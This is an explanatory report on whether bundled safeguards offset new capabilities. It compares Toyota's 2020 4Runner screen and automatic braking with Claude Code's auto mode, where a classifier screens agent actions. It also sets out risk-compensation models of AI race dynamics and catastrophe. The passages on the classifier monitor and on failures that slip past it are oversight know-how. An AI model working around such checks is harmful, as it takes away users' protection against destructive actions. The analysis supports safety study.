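# Whether safety features sold with new capabilities offset the risks those capabilities add

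## What a bundled safety feature is and how net safety is counted

Companies often release a new function and a new protection against accidents in the same product. A car may get a bigger screen along with automatic brakes. An artificial intelligence (AI) system may be allowed to act without asking its user, but with an automatic check on its actions. The function can add danger, and the protection removes some. People may also behave differently once they have both, so a list of features is not enough to tell whether the new version is safer.

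Toyota made such a change to its 4Runner sport utility vehicle for the 2020 model year. According to Toyota's press release *The Adventurer* (2019), every version got an 8-inch touchscreen that works with Apple CarPlay, Android Auto and Amazon Alexa. Each also got a pre-collision system with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision. The previous model had a 6.1-inch touchscreen, according to The Drive's *2020 Toyota 4Runner Packs New Tech, Off-Road Venture Edition*.

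The software counterpart is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent can take actions, such as editing files and running commands, as well as answer questions. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting that lets it proceed without asking. A program called a classifier sorts each action as safe or risky before it runs, and blocks those that look destructive.

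### Capabilities, hazards and safeguards

A capability is something a product can newly do or do better, whatever the reason for adding it, such as the bigger screen or the freedom to act. A hazard is a way a product can cause harm. A safeguard is a feature meant to prevent harm or make it less severe, and a bundle is a capability and a safeguard released together in one product.

Carmakers use some of these words more loosely. Toyota wrote in its announcement of the 2017 Corolla that its safety package "bundles" the pre-collision system with lane alerts, automatic high beams and radar cruise control. But radar cruise control, which keeps the car's distance from the one ahead, mainly lets the driver do less, so it is a capability even though Toyota sells it as a safety feature.

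Engineers sometimes use "hazard" more narrowly. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) review the definitions in the main industry standards. ISO 26262, which covers the electronics of road vehicles, restricts hazards to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A touchscreen that works as designed but draws the driver's eyes off the road would fall outside that definition, but it has to count here because a capability can cause harm without malfunctioning.

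Exposure is how much people use a product, in miles, sessions, actions or users. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. The injury researcher James Hedlund described it as the theory that people "use up" the extra safety. Compensation can be partial. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a 2023 study of how close people stood to one another during the Covid-19 pandemic, distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis, the stronger hypothesis that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. The study found at best partial compensation.

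Risk compensation is easy to confuse with added hazard. A driver who reads messages on a new screen adds a hazard even if the brakes have not changed. The behavior counts as risk compensation only if the driver reads more messages because the brakes are better.

### The accounting rule

Net safety is the change in total expected harm once the added hazard, the safeguard and any change in use are all in the sum. For each hazard:

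expected harm = uses × chance of a hazardous event per use × severity × share of events the safeguard fails to stop

The total is the sum over all hazards. The factors follow, with small changes, the breakdown of risk for automated cars in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025): how often a source of danger appears, how long the car operates where someone could get hurt, whether the car or a person can still control the event, and how bad the injury would be. Some safeguards, such as a brake that slows the car before an unavoidable impact, reduce severity instead of preventing the event.

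In a hypothetical example, the new version of a product is more useful, so use rises by half. The new capability doubles the number of hazardous events per use, severity stays the same, and the safeguard stops 60% of events, leaving 40%. Harm is then 1.5 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.2 times the old level, a 20% increase even though the safeguard works as intended.

Because events have tripled, the safeguard would have to stop two thirds of them to break even. A safeguard that stops 60% of events can offset a 2.5-fold rise in events, one that stops 90% can offset a tenfold rise, and one that stops 95% can offset a twentyfold rise. Small improvements to an already very good safeguard therefore matter far more than they seem to.

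In the same example, harm per use is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the old level. A company that counted harm this way would correctly report a 20% reduction, even though total harm rose by 20%. Harm per use matters to a single user deciding whether to do one more task, while hospitals and insurers deal with the total. The extra use presumably also brings benefits, which the rule doesn't count.

Changes in use can be large enough to matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that business customers who had adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. If risky actions increased by the same proportion, harm per action would have to fall by a fifth to keep total harm the same. But keen adopters may have been more productive anyway, and nobody knows whether risk rises with the number of pull requests.

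Net safety also depends on what the extra use replaces. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis could be as safe as human-driven cars and still make travel more dangerous by drawing passengers from trains and buses, which are far safer than cars.

A safeguard usually covers only some hazards, so the rule has to add up the harm from all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rear-end collisions cause 30 of every 100 injuries and that automatic braking prevents half of those 30. The total falls to 85. If a distracting screen then raises every kind of injury by the same proportion, a rise of about 18% brings the total back to 100. Someone who counted only rear-end collisions would conclude that the screen could double the danger before cancelling the brake's benefit.

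Industry practice does not always require engineers to add up risks. Under ISO 26262, as Koopman and Widen describe it, engineers reduce the risk from each hazard to an acceptable level, one hazard at a time, but have no explicit duty to calculate the whole vehicle's net risk. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends summing the risks.

Laboratory tests of a safeguard tend to measure only the last factor in the rule, the share of events that get through. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies lessons from car safety to AI (AUC is a common score for a classifier's accuracy), holds that safety can only be judged in the context of use. It also warns that operators may take more risks when they are better protected. Under the rule above, context matters even if operators do not respond this way, because the capability can raise hazard and exposure without anyone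 becoming less careful.

### Safer than what?

"Safer" needs something to be safer than, and for a bundle there are three candidates. With harm from the old product set at 100, the invented example gives:

| Version | Uses | Events per use | Share not stopped | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| New capability, no safeguard | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 300 |
| Safeguard, no new capability | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 40 |
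| Bundle | 1.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 120 |

The bundle causes 60% less harm than the new capability would without the safeguard. But it causes 20% more harm than the old product, and three times as much as there would have been if the company had released only the safeguard.

Anthropic has made two of these comparisons for auto mode. In its launch post, it compared the bundle with the capability alone, saying that auto mode carries less risk than skipping all permission checks, as some developers already did. When the company made auto mode the default on several plans, it compared the feature with the old product, in which users approve each action by hand, and reported that auto mode did at least as well on every measure tested. Neither post reports the remaining comparison, with a tool that asks the user and also runs the classifier. Such a tool might be safer than either auto mode or manual approval,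 or users might stop reading the prompts because they trust the classifier.

None of the three comparisons is right for every purpose. The unguarded version is a fair baseline for people who would use a capability without safeguards whatever the company did, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. It is a poor baseline for people who would have been too wary to use the capability that way. The table's figures are based on use rising by half even with no safeguard. If use had stayed flat, the unguarded product would have caused harm of 200 instead of 300, and the bundle would look less impressive.

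The comparison with the safeguard alone is the easiest to forget, because a product with only the safeguard often doesn't exist. For the 4Runner, it would be a 2020 model with the new brakes and the old screen. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the report of a European Commission expert group that met in 2019 and 2020, calls for this kind of comparison. Automated cars often have modern safety equipment unrelated to their automation, so the group wants their safety records compared with those of conventional cars that have the same equipment.

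### Measuring how much of a benefit people use up

The offset is the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that changed behaviour cancels. Suppose engineers predict that a safeguard will cut injuries by 40% if behaviour stays the same, but injuries actually fall by 30%. The offset is then 1 − 30/40, or 25%.

The measure comes from road safety. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, writes it as

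actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

where f stands for the users' reaction. In the example f is −0.25, and the offset is simply f with the sign reversed. If f is −1, the measure has achieved nothing. Evans quotes a 1949 paper by Smeed on the belief that better roads only make people drive faster, so that accidents stay the same. Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be some such tendency, but saw no reason why it should cancel the benefit exactly.

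People's response to a safety measure can also more than cancel its benefit. Evans cites a five-year study of painted pedestrian crossings in which cars hit 177 people at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. Much of that gap arose because more people used the marked crossings, but per pedestrian the marked ones were still about twice as dangerous. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer than the drivers' behaviour justified. f can also be positive, if a measure makes people more careful.

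Because of this range, Evans avoids the term "risk compensation" and prefers "human behavior feedback". His stronger objection is that "risk compensation" names a cause before anyone has shown it. The same caution applies to the offset. If the engineers were too optimistic, and the safeguard could never have prevented more than 30% of injuries, the calculation still gives an offset of 25% even though no one's behaviour has changed. Calling the shortfall an offset therefore requires separate evidence about behaviour.

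Weak safeguards are easier to cancel than strong ones. If a safeguard cuts injuries by 40%, the underlying danger has to rise by two thirds to bring them back to the old level, but if it cuts them by 10%, a rise of 11% is enough. A small offset doesn't guarantee that a bundle is safe. In the invented product above, the safeguard stopped exactly the share of events its makers predicted, so the offset was zero, but total harm still rose.

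### Who bears the harm, and the positive risk balance

Even a correct total can hide a shift of harm from users to bystanders. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated driving system that halves road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. If 20 of the original 100 deaths were pedestrians, the new total would be 50, including 40 pedestrians, and deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10. Bundles are prone to this kind of shift because the owner benefits from the capability while other people may bear part of the risk.

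The best-known official test for automated driving looks at total harm. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) said automated systems should not be licensed unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". It called this a "positive balance of risks" (engineers now say "positive risk balance") and accepted some unavoidable risk as long as the balance is clearly positive.

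This comparison with the old product leaves open which human driver to use as the baseline and which harms to count. Nolte and colleagues found that United Nations rules and the United Kingdom's 2024 act both use a careful and competent driver, a stricter standard than the average driver. One passage of Germany's regulation calls for automated cars that are as safe as human-driven ones, while another calls for cars that are safer. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) observes that people usually state the balance in deaths, and argues for including injuries and checking whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

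The commission meant the balance to apply alongside its other rules. One of these forbids offsetting victims against one another and bars those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who have no part in them. The commission would allow programming that minimises the number of victims if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compares this to vaccination, where nobody knows beforehand who will be among the few harmed. A system that saved drivers at the expense of pedestrians could pass the test of total harm but would be very hard to reconcile with these conditions.

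Koopman and Widen want to go further and treat safety as a set of constraints, with a limit on net risk as only one of them. The European expert group made the point about bystanders an explicit requirement that no category of road user, whether pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or passengers, should face more risk from automated cars than from conventional driving. Cleaner air or lighter traffic cannot make up for added injuries. The requirement also applies to each new model and each update separately, so a good average across all automated cars would not satisfy it. Applied to the 4Runner, a rule like that would require that cyclists and pedestrians be at least as safe around the 2020 model, with its larger screen and new brakes, as around the 2019 one.

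## Models of when safety gains are spent on more capability

The accounting rule for net safety treats hazard and use as fixed. But drivers choose how fast to go and companies choose what to release, and a safeguard can change both choices. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of when people keep the benefit of a safeguard and when they trade it for something else they want. These models can show what the size of the effect depends on, but they can't measure it in a real case.

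### The driver who trades safety for speed

The best-known model comes from Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago. He argued in 1975 that seat belts encourage more reckless driving because they make a crash less harmful to the driver, a claim retold in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) summarises the underlying theory, in which drivers have a "demand for risk" tied to how intensely they drive. Their wish to earn more and the loss they expect from a crash both affect that intensity.

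As an invented example, suppose the chance of a crash grows with the square of speed, and every doubling of speed is worth the same to the driver. The driver speeds up until going slightly faster adds as much expected injury as benefit. If a seat belt then halves the driver's injury from each crash, the driver's best speed rises by about 41%, which doubles the number of crashes. The driver's expected injury is the same as before, but the danger to pedestrians doubles because there are twice as many crashes and the belt doesn't protect them.

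The result depends heavily on how much the driver gains from extra speed. If traffic sets the pace, the driver can hardly go faster and keeps nearly all of the seat belt's benefit. So the theory predicts that drivers will speed up, but gives very little indication of how much. Peltzman thought the American death figures showed a full offset, and other researchers have disputed this ever since.

### Trammell's model of one developer

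The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, applied the idea to a company developing AI. People outside the company first do some amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe, and the chance of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

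At C = 0 survival is certain. It falls as C rises, but more slowly if there has been more safety work.

The company's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. Here k is how much better life without the system is than the catastrophe, so it is positive for anyone who would rather have no AI than a disaster. The company therefore picks the C that maximises

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability raises the payoff by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by the proportion 1/S. The company stops where these are equal, which gives

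C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the company does best by not deploying anything.

When k = 1 and S = 2, the company chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is exp(−1/2), about 61%. If outsiders double the safety work to S = 4, the company moves to C = 3, and the chance of survival falls to exp(−3/4), about 47%. Had the company stayed at C = 1, the chance of survival would have risen to 78%, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points. Instead, the chance of catastrophe rose by 13 points, so the added capability offset about 178% of the expected safety gain.

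The company values the extra capability, so its expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to 1.9 and its choice is not a mistake. People who get nothing from the capability and only want to survive are worse off.

Trammell compares the result to shopping. When carrots become cheaper, people may buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, safety work reduces the survival given up for each unit of C, so the company may choose more C and less survival. If k is zero, the company doubles C whenever S doubles, and survival stays at 37%. If k is positive, safety work lowers survival, because k is what the company has to lose. It keeps the company cautious when S is low, but as C grows, k becomes small by comparison and the caution fades. In this version, safety work raises survival only if k is negative, meaning the company considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

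Trammell also tried replacing the exponential curve with P = 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, survival again stayed the same regardless of the amount of safety work, this time at two thirds. With k = 1, the loss is far smaller than under the exponential curve: raising S from 5 to 16 doubles C from 1 to 2 but lowers survival only from 80% to 75%. Survival falls under both curves when k = 1, but the size of the fall depends on the curve's shape, which nobody has measured.

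### Why a ceiling on capability matters

So far the company can always gain by going further. Most products eventually reach a point where going further is impossible or not worth the money. Suppose C cannot exceed 3:

| Safety work S | C without a ceiling | Survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
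| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

At S = 4 the company reaches the ceiling. It can't add more capability after that, so further safety work raises survival. At S = 8 it would choose a capability of 7 without the ceiling but is limited to 3, so survival is 69% instead of 42%. Even so, safety work has to triple, from 2 to 6, to bring survival back to where it started, and a programme that only doubled it would have lowered survival.

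Aviation has been through both halves of this curve. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements made mass aviation possible, which made crashes possible on a new scale. Once flying was widespread, further work greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight. An airline would now gain little by giving up safety, because flying as recklessly as it could would only make tickets slightly cheaper and save passengers a few minutes.

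In motor racing, by contrast, driving slightly faster can noticeably improve the chance of winning. Drivers who are holding back for fear of a crash therefore have a strong reason to speed up when the car gets safer. Trammell suggests this is why studies of American stock-car racing seem to find more compensation than studies of ordinary driving.

Trammell expects safety work to backfire when two conditions hold: life without the system is better than the catastrophe, and the company is far below the level of capability it would choose if safety were no concern. He thinks compensation is usually only partial in practice, mainly because the second condition often fails. If most past safety work went into things people were already using about as much as they wanted to, the model doesn't imply that most of it backfired.

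A regulator can also cap capability where the market doesn't. In the example, a rule holding C at 3 raises survival from 42% to 69% when S = 8.

### Time lags and mistaken beliefs

The company in the model responds immediately, but real companies and drivers take time to notice that something has become safer, and longer to change what they do. In the example with k = 1, survival would be 78% just after the safety work doubled, then fall gradually to 47% as the company adjusted. Trammell considers this temporary benefit a reason to prefer safety work in areas where the response is slow. The lag also makes the effect hard to detect. If companies' releases don't change in the month after a safety paper is published, that is almost no evidence about the long run.

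The company may also overestimate how safe its system is. Suppose it always believes that twice as much safety work exists as really does. It then chooses C = 2S − 1, and survival is 22% at S = 2 and 17% at S = 4. Survival is lower than when the company judges safety correctly, and extra safety work still reduces it.

The outcome is worse if the company overestimates what a new safeguard adds. Suppose S stays at 2, but the company adds a useless safeguard and believes S is now 4. The company then raises C from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61% to 22%. If a real improvement went unnoticed instead, C would stay at 1 and survival would rise to 78%. Trammell therefore prefers safety work that people underrate, though a company can hardly adopt a safeguard it doesn't know about.

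Testing therefore plays a different role from other safety work. If a company learns from an evaluation that its system is riskier than it thought, it chooses a lower C. Trammell mentions such evaluations as a way around the problem, but notes that they might backfire for other reasons.

The model leaves out the possibility that companies respond to outside safety work by doing less of their own. Trammell calls this crowding out and keeps it separate from risk compensation, but in practice it would further reduce the safety gains.

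### Whether developers are holding anything back

A reader of Trammell's post objected that the argument only works if safety concerns are holding companies back a lot, and that they weren't. If AI developers are already going about as fast as they can, safety work has no restraint to remove, so it simply reduces risk. The reader accepted that developers might be more restrained in the future, but argued that the main danger then would be a single developer who saw less risk than the others and went ahead. Much of current safety research, the reader added, helps prevent this by giving developers a shared picture of the risk.

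Trammell mostly agreed. He added a note saying it wasn't obvious whether risk compensation mattered much for AI. He guessed that the second condition mostly failed at the time, but expected this to change. If developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with large risks, they would have much more reason to hold back, and so more restraint to give up when safety improved.

That exchange dates from 2024. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slowing capability development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. These statements don't refute the objection, because the companies may not slow down, but they make Trammell's condition easier to imagine. Good news about safety could weaken the restraint that executives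 describe when they say they would go slower if their rivals did.

### Competition and the performance boundary

The company in Trammell's model has no rivals. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models several competing firms. Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built the app with them, describes the model in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Each firm faces a curve showing the best performance it can get at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough lifts the curve, so a firm that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But firms can also trade the added safety for performance that helps them beat their rivals, and competition can eliminate the whole safety benefit this way.

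Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the equations of a closely related model. A firm divides its computing power between performance and safety:

performance p = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety s = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × p^(−θ)

The factor θ measures how much harder it is to keep a more powerful system safe. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). Suppose there are two equal firms, θ is 1, and a discovery doubles A. If both firms respond by doubling their performance, s returns to its original value and each firm still has a 50% chance of winning. The extra performance has used up the entire safety gain, but a firm that did not match the other's increase would have fallen behind. Whether they would go that far depends on the price of computing power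 and on how much a disaster would hurt them.

The performance boundary is the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. It works like the ceiling in Trammell's model. Firms that care little about safety are likely to be at the boundary already, so they can't turn a safety breakthrough into more performance, and the breakthrough makes them safer. More careful firms stay below the boundary, so they can still increase performance. For them, small breakthroughs may not raise total safety, which rises only after a breakthrough large enough to take them to the boundary.

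Extra safety work may therefore do the most good at the firms that care least about safety, though those firms are still the more dangerous ones. As Modeling Cooperation acknowledges, the model leaves out the possibility that a safety breakthrough encourages researchers to develop technologies that push the boundary out, which would undo some of the benefit.

Trammell finds that safety work readily backfires, while Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. In Modeling Cooperation's model, risk rises only if who wins follows a particular formula and the safety improvement works equally well at every level of performance. Trammell's formula assumes such an improvement, since doubling S always lets the company double C at the same risk. Many real safeguards don't work equally well at every level. A safeguard that protects a modest system but fails on a powerful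 one gives firms no reason to build the powerful one, and Modeling Cooperation lists such improvements among those that reduce risk. Making only the leading firm safer can also reduce risk.

### What the models of 2026 add on racing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. AGI means a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.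 When there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer because they then have enough for both speed and safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain is lost when companies race. In the model, three companies move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. In the baseline, the companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

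If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed pace, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, the companies raise the research share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Over the range of improvements that Gan tried, racing cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk. This offset is much smaller than in Trammell's example, and the companies end up safer.

The response reverses when safety research is less productive. When Gan cut its productivity by a quarter, the companies raced at the maximum possible research share of 95%, with a risk of 89%. Restoring the lost productivity makes them slow down. A company benefits from delay only if safety research makes good progress in the meantime, so better safety research can increase restraint as well as reduce it.

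In a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to a limit on speed. Gan also asks what this accord could achieve. If every company raised the share of its computing power going to safety from 5% to 25%, the racing risk would fall to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, because they all start from an assumed 75% risk and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the 50% research share.

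Fudenberg and Koh reach a similarly mixed conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, with 1 as the fastest speed at which firms can develop. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold. Starting level at the threshold, both firms do better by keeping pace with it than by racing when

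effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (growth in profits when both race)

The right-hand side is the profit growth firms give up by pacing. If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, they give up 5 points of growth, so pacing is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 5% a year. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, a hazard of 1% a year is enough. Faster safety progress therefore favours restraint but doesn't guarantee it. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing can remain an equilibrium in which each firm races because it expects the other to.

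*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model by the same economists, in which the danger comes from developing new technology and ends when the firms stop. If the firms can see each other stop, they stop by the time the hazard has risen to the rate at which further progress raises profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% per unit of progress, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points per unit. The firms stop after 5 units, with a 22% chance of disaster along the way. A safeguard that halves the hazard at every level would cut this chance to 12% if they still stopped after 5 units. Instead, they continue to 10 units, and the chance of disaster rises to 39%. This is the same result as Trammell's, in a model with two firms.

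Safety progress encourages restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because safety keeps improving while the firms wait, so they gain by waiting. It undoes restraint in the example based on *Racing to Ruin* because the firms already have the safeguard and waiting doesn't improve it. A company that releases a safeguard in a bundle also already has it, so the *Racing to Ruin* example is probably the better guide for bundles, unless the company expects a much better safeguard soon.

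In both models, restraint also depends on what firms know about each other. Cooperation becomes harder if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, or if it can hide progress inside the company. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release too early to be first, but that competition can also go wrong when firms hold off to learn from their rivals' experiments.

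### The Doomed Rock Climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument, that under certain assumptions safety measures for AI are dangerous in themselves. They begin with a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk will get her higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns broken bones into a likely death. Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

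1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur at some point. The authors suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to go.
3. **Comparison.** With safety measures, AI is expected to be more powerful at its first failure than without them.
4. **Common decency.** People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

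If all four premises are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The second and third premises are about expected outcomes, so the argument still holds under some uncertainty. For example, we may not know whether there are pillows or spikes under a climber, but a fall from higher up can still be worse on average.

The paper does not object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance. A sterile scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time. It concedes that checklists may have helped bring about bigger planes and deadlier crashes, but most people think the benefits of air travel outweigh this.

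An optimist rejects the first premise and says safety can stay ahead of danger. Cappelen and colleagues argue that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because the first one would then come later, when AI is more powerful. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles to this. First, safety measures depend on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits how reliable they can get. Second, getting closer to perfect safety takes increasingly precise control, while causing damage takes no precision. Third, if AI supplies the protection, the balance between its power to protect and its power to harm will fluctuate, and a disaster could happen in a single moment when the power to harm is greater.

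A mitigator accepts that failure will come but wants to reduce the harm, as a net would for the climber, and so rejects the second premise. The paper accepts ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral against a virus that an AI system spreads. For the largest disasters, it argues that the same obstacles apply and that repairing damage is harder than preventing it. Mitigation can also delay failures until AI is more powerful. The paper allows an exception for measures like handles fixed to the rock, which make climbing easier but also let a falling climber slow herself. The climber gets higher, but a fall might still do less damage on average.

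A holist looks beyond the first failure, and the authors consider three versions of this view. The first is that a serious failure teaches people enough to prevent later ones. The authors answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. The second is that AI's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe, which the authors consider a gamble on very uncertain goods. The third is that catastrophe will come whatever anyone does. If a terrorist is going to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved, it would be absurd to let the village be destroyed so that the first attack is smaller. The authors agree about the village, but reply that nobody can be certain of an AI catastrophe, and that an appearance of safety may attract funding and bring one about sooner.

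The village example points to a weakness in the whole argument, which ranks actions by how bad the first failure is. Suppose a product would fail 100 times, doing one unit of harm each time. A safeguard prevents 90 of those failures but encourages a more powerful version, so each of the other 10 does two units of harm. The first failure comes later and is worse, but total harm falls from 100 units to 20. Ranking actions by the first failure makes sense only if that failure would leave little to protect.

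The chalk example also assumes the third premise, since the chalk does nothing except get the climber higher. In Trammell's terms, she turns all of her extra safety into height, and the mountain has no top. In a reply to *AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that many safety advocates mainly want a pause, which in the analogy would keep the climber near the ground.

### Which premises a real launch meets

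Toyota's 2020 4Runner, with its bigger screen and new automatic brakes, meets few of these premises. Some of these cars will crash, but each can do only limited damage, and crashes don't get steadily worse as the model ages. The third premise looks weakest. Carmakers were fitting bigger screens because buyers wanted them, and there is no sign that Toyota had kept the old screen small until better brakes arrived. If Toyota wasn't holding back, the brakes didn't lead it to fit a bigger screen, and any risk compensation would have to come from drivers.

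Claude Code's auto mode is closer to the chalk example, because its classifier replaced approval prompts that had restrained the agent. The second and third premises are plausible here, since an agent with access to more systems can do more damage, and a harmful action that gets past the classifier happens while the agent is working with more freedom. The first premise holds only for ordinary failures, such as deleted files, which are far below the paper's threshold of 10,000 deaths. Because these failures happen repeatedly, their total harm matters more than the first failure, and that total may well fall.

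Auto mode's users also differ in whether they were already at the performance boundary. Those who ran Claude Code with permission checks switched off had no more freedom to give the agent, so the classifier is close to a pure gain for them, unless they now use the agent more or on riskier work. Users who had been approving each action were below the boundary, so they can trade the new protection for more freedom for the agent.

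## Experiments on dashboard screens and driver attention

Whether better brakes make up for a bigger screen depends partly on how much danger the screen adds. Researchers can measure some of that danger by giving drivers tasks on a screen and recording how their steering and eye movements change. These experiments give an idea of how dangerous each use is, but they don't measure how often people use the screen in their own cars or how many lapses in attention end in a crash.

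### Tapping a screen in a simulator

In *Touchscreens in Motion* (2025), Shen, Hwang and colleagues put 16 people in a driving simulator with a 12.4-inch tablet to the right of the steering wheel. The team came from the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute, which helped pay for the work. The drivers followed a fixed route through a simulated town while tapping circles 6.9 to 10.3 mm wide, arranged in a ring. The researchers told them to put safe driving first.

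To vary the mental load, the researchers added a memory task in three of the four conditions. Drivers heard a number from a loudspeaker every 2.5 seconds and had to repeat either that number or the one that came one or two places earlier. In the fourth condition they only drove and tapped. Every driver went through all four conditions, in varying order. The drivers' median rating of mental load rose from 9.5 out of 20 without the memory task to 16 with its hardest version, which also widened their pupils.

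The main driving measure was lateral deviation, the distance between the middle of the car and the centreline of the road. It averaged 35.5 cm without the screen and 40.6 cm with it, a rise of 14%. The paper's abstract gives the rise as 41.9%, but that figure matches the increase in the standard deviation (the spread of results around the average), which went from 8.6 to 12.2 cm. Drivers used the accelerator as steadily with the screen as without it. Everyone did the drive without the screen first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

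For the tapping, the team used Fitts's law, a standard rule relating the time a pointing movement takes to its difficulty:

difficulty in bits = log₂(distance ÷ target width + 1)

Tapping a circle 6.9 mm wide and 120 mm away has a difficulty of 4.2 bits. Throughput is the difficulty divided by the time taken, after a correction for where the finger actually started and landed. The drivers managed 2.42 bits per second, 58.1% less than the 5.78 managed by eight other people who did the task without driving. At those rates, a 4.2-bit tap takes about 1.7 seconds while driving and 0.7 seconds without driving. The two groups were different people, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

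Much of the delay probably came from looking for the target rather than reaching for it. In 63% of taps without the number task, drivers began reaching before they looked away from the road, and their fingers often hovered briefly while they found the target.

Usable eye-tracking data came from 13 drivers. Their looks away from the road lasted 1,207 milliseconds on average without the number task and 889 milliseconds under the highest load, about 26% less. The share of looks longer than two seconds, the limit recommended by the US road safety agency NHTSA, fell from 16.0% to 7.2%.

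These shorter glances are a cautious response, the opposite of risk compensation, though the researchers had asked drivers to put safety first. Shorter glances also don't necessarily mean safer driving. Lane-keeping did not change significantly with mental load, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the longest safe glance may be shorter when the driver's mind is busy. Even under the highest load, drivers looked at the road only about half the time.

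The experiment is good evidence that using a screen and driving interfere with each other, even when people are trying to drive well. But the drivers were 26 years old on average, and six of them drove once a month or less. They encountered no other cars or pedestrians, and they tapped the screen continuously, which hardly anyone does in a real car. The experiment had no crashes, so we can't use it to estimate the injuries that 5 cm of drift would cause.

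### Screen size and layout

The size of the screen matters as well as its use. Shen and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ma and colleagues in which 10-inch and 17-inch screens distracted drivers more than 7-inch and 9-inch ones. The 2020 4Runner's 8-inch screen would fall in the smaller group, so the finding is of little help in judging Toyota's change.

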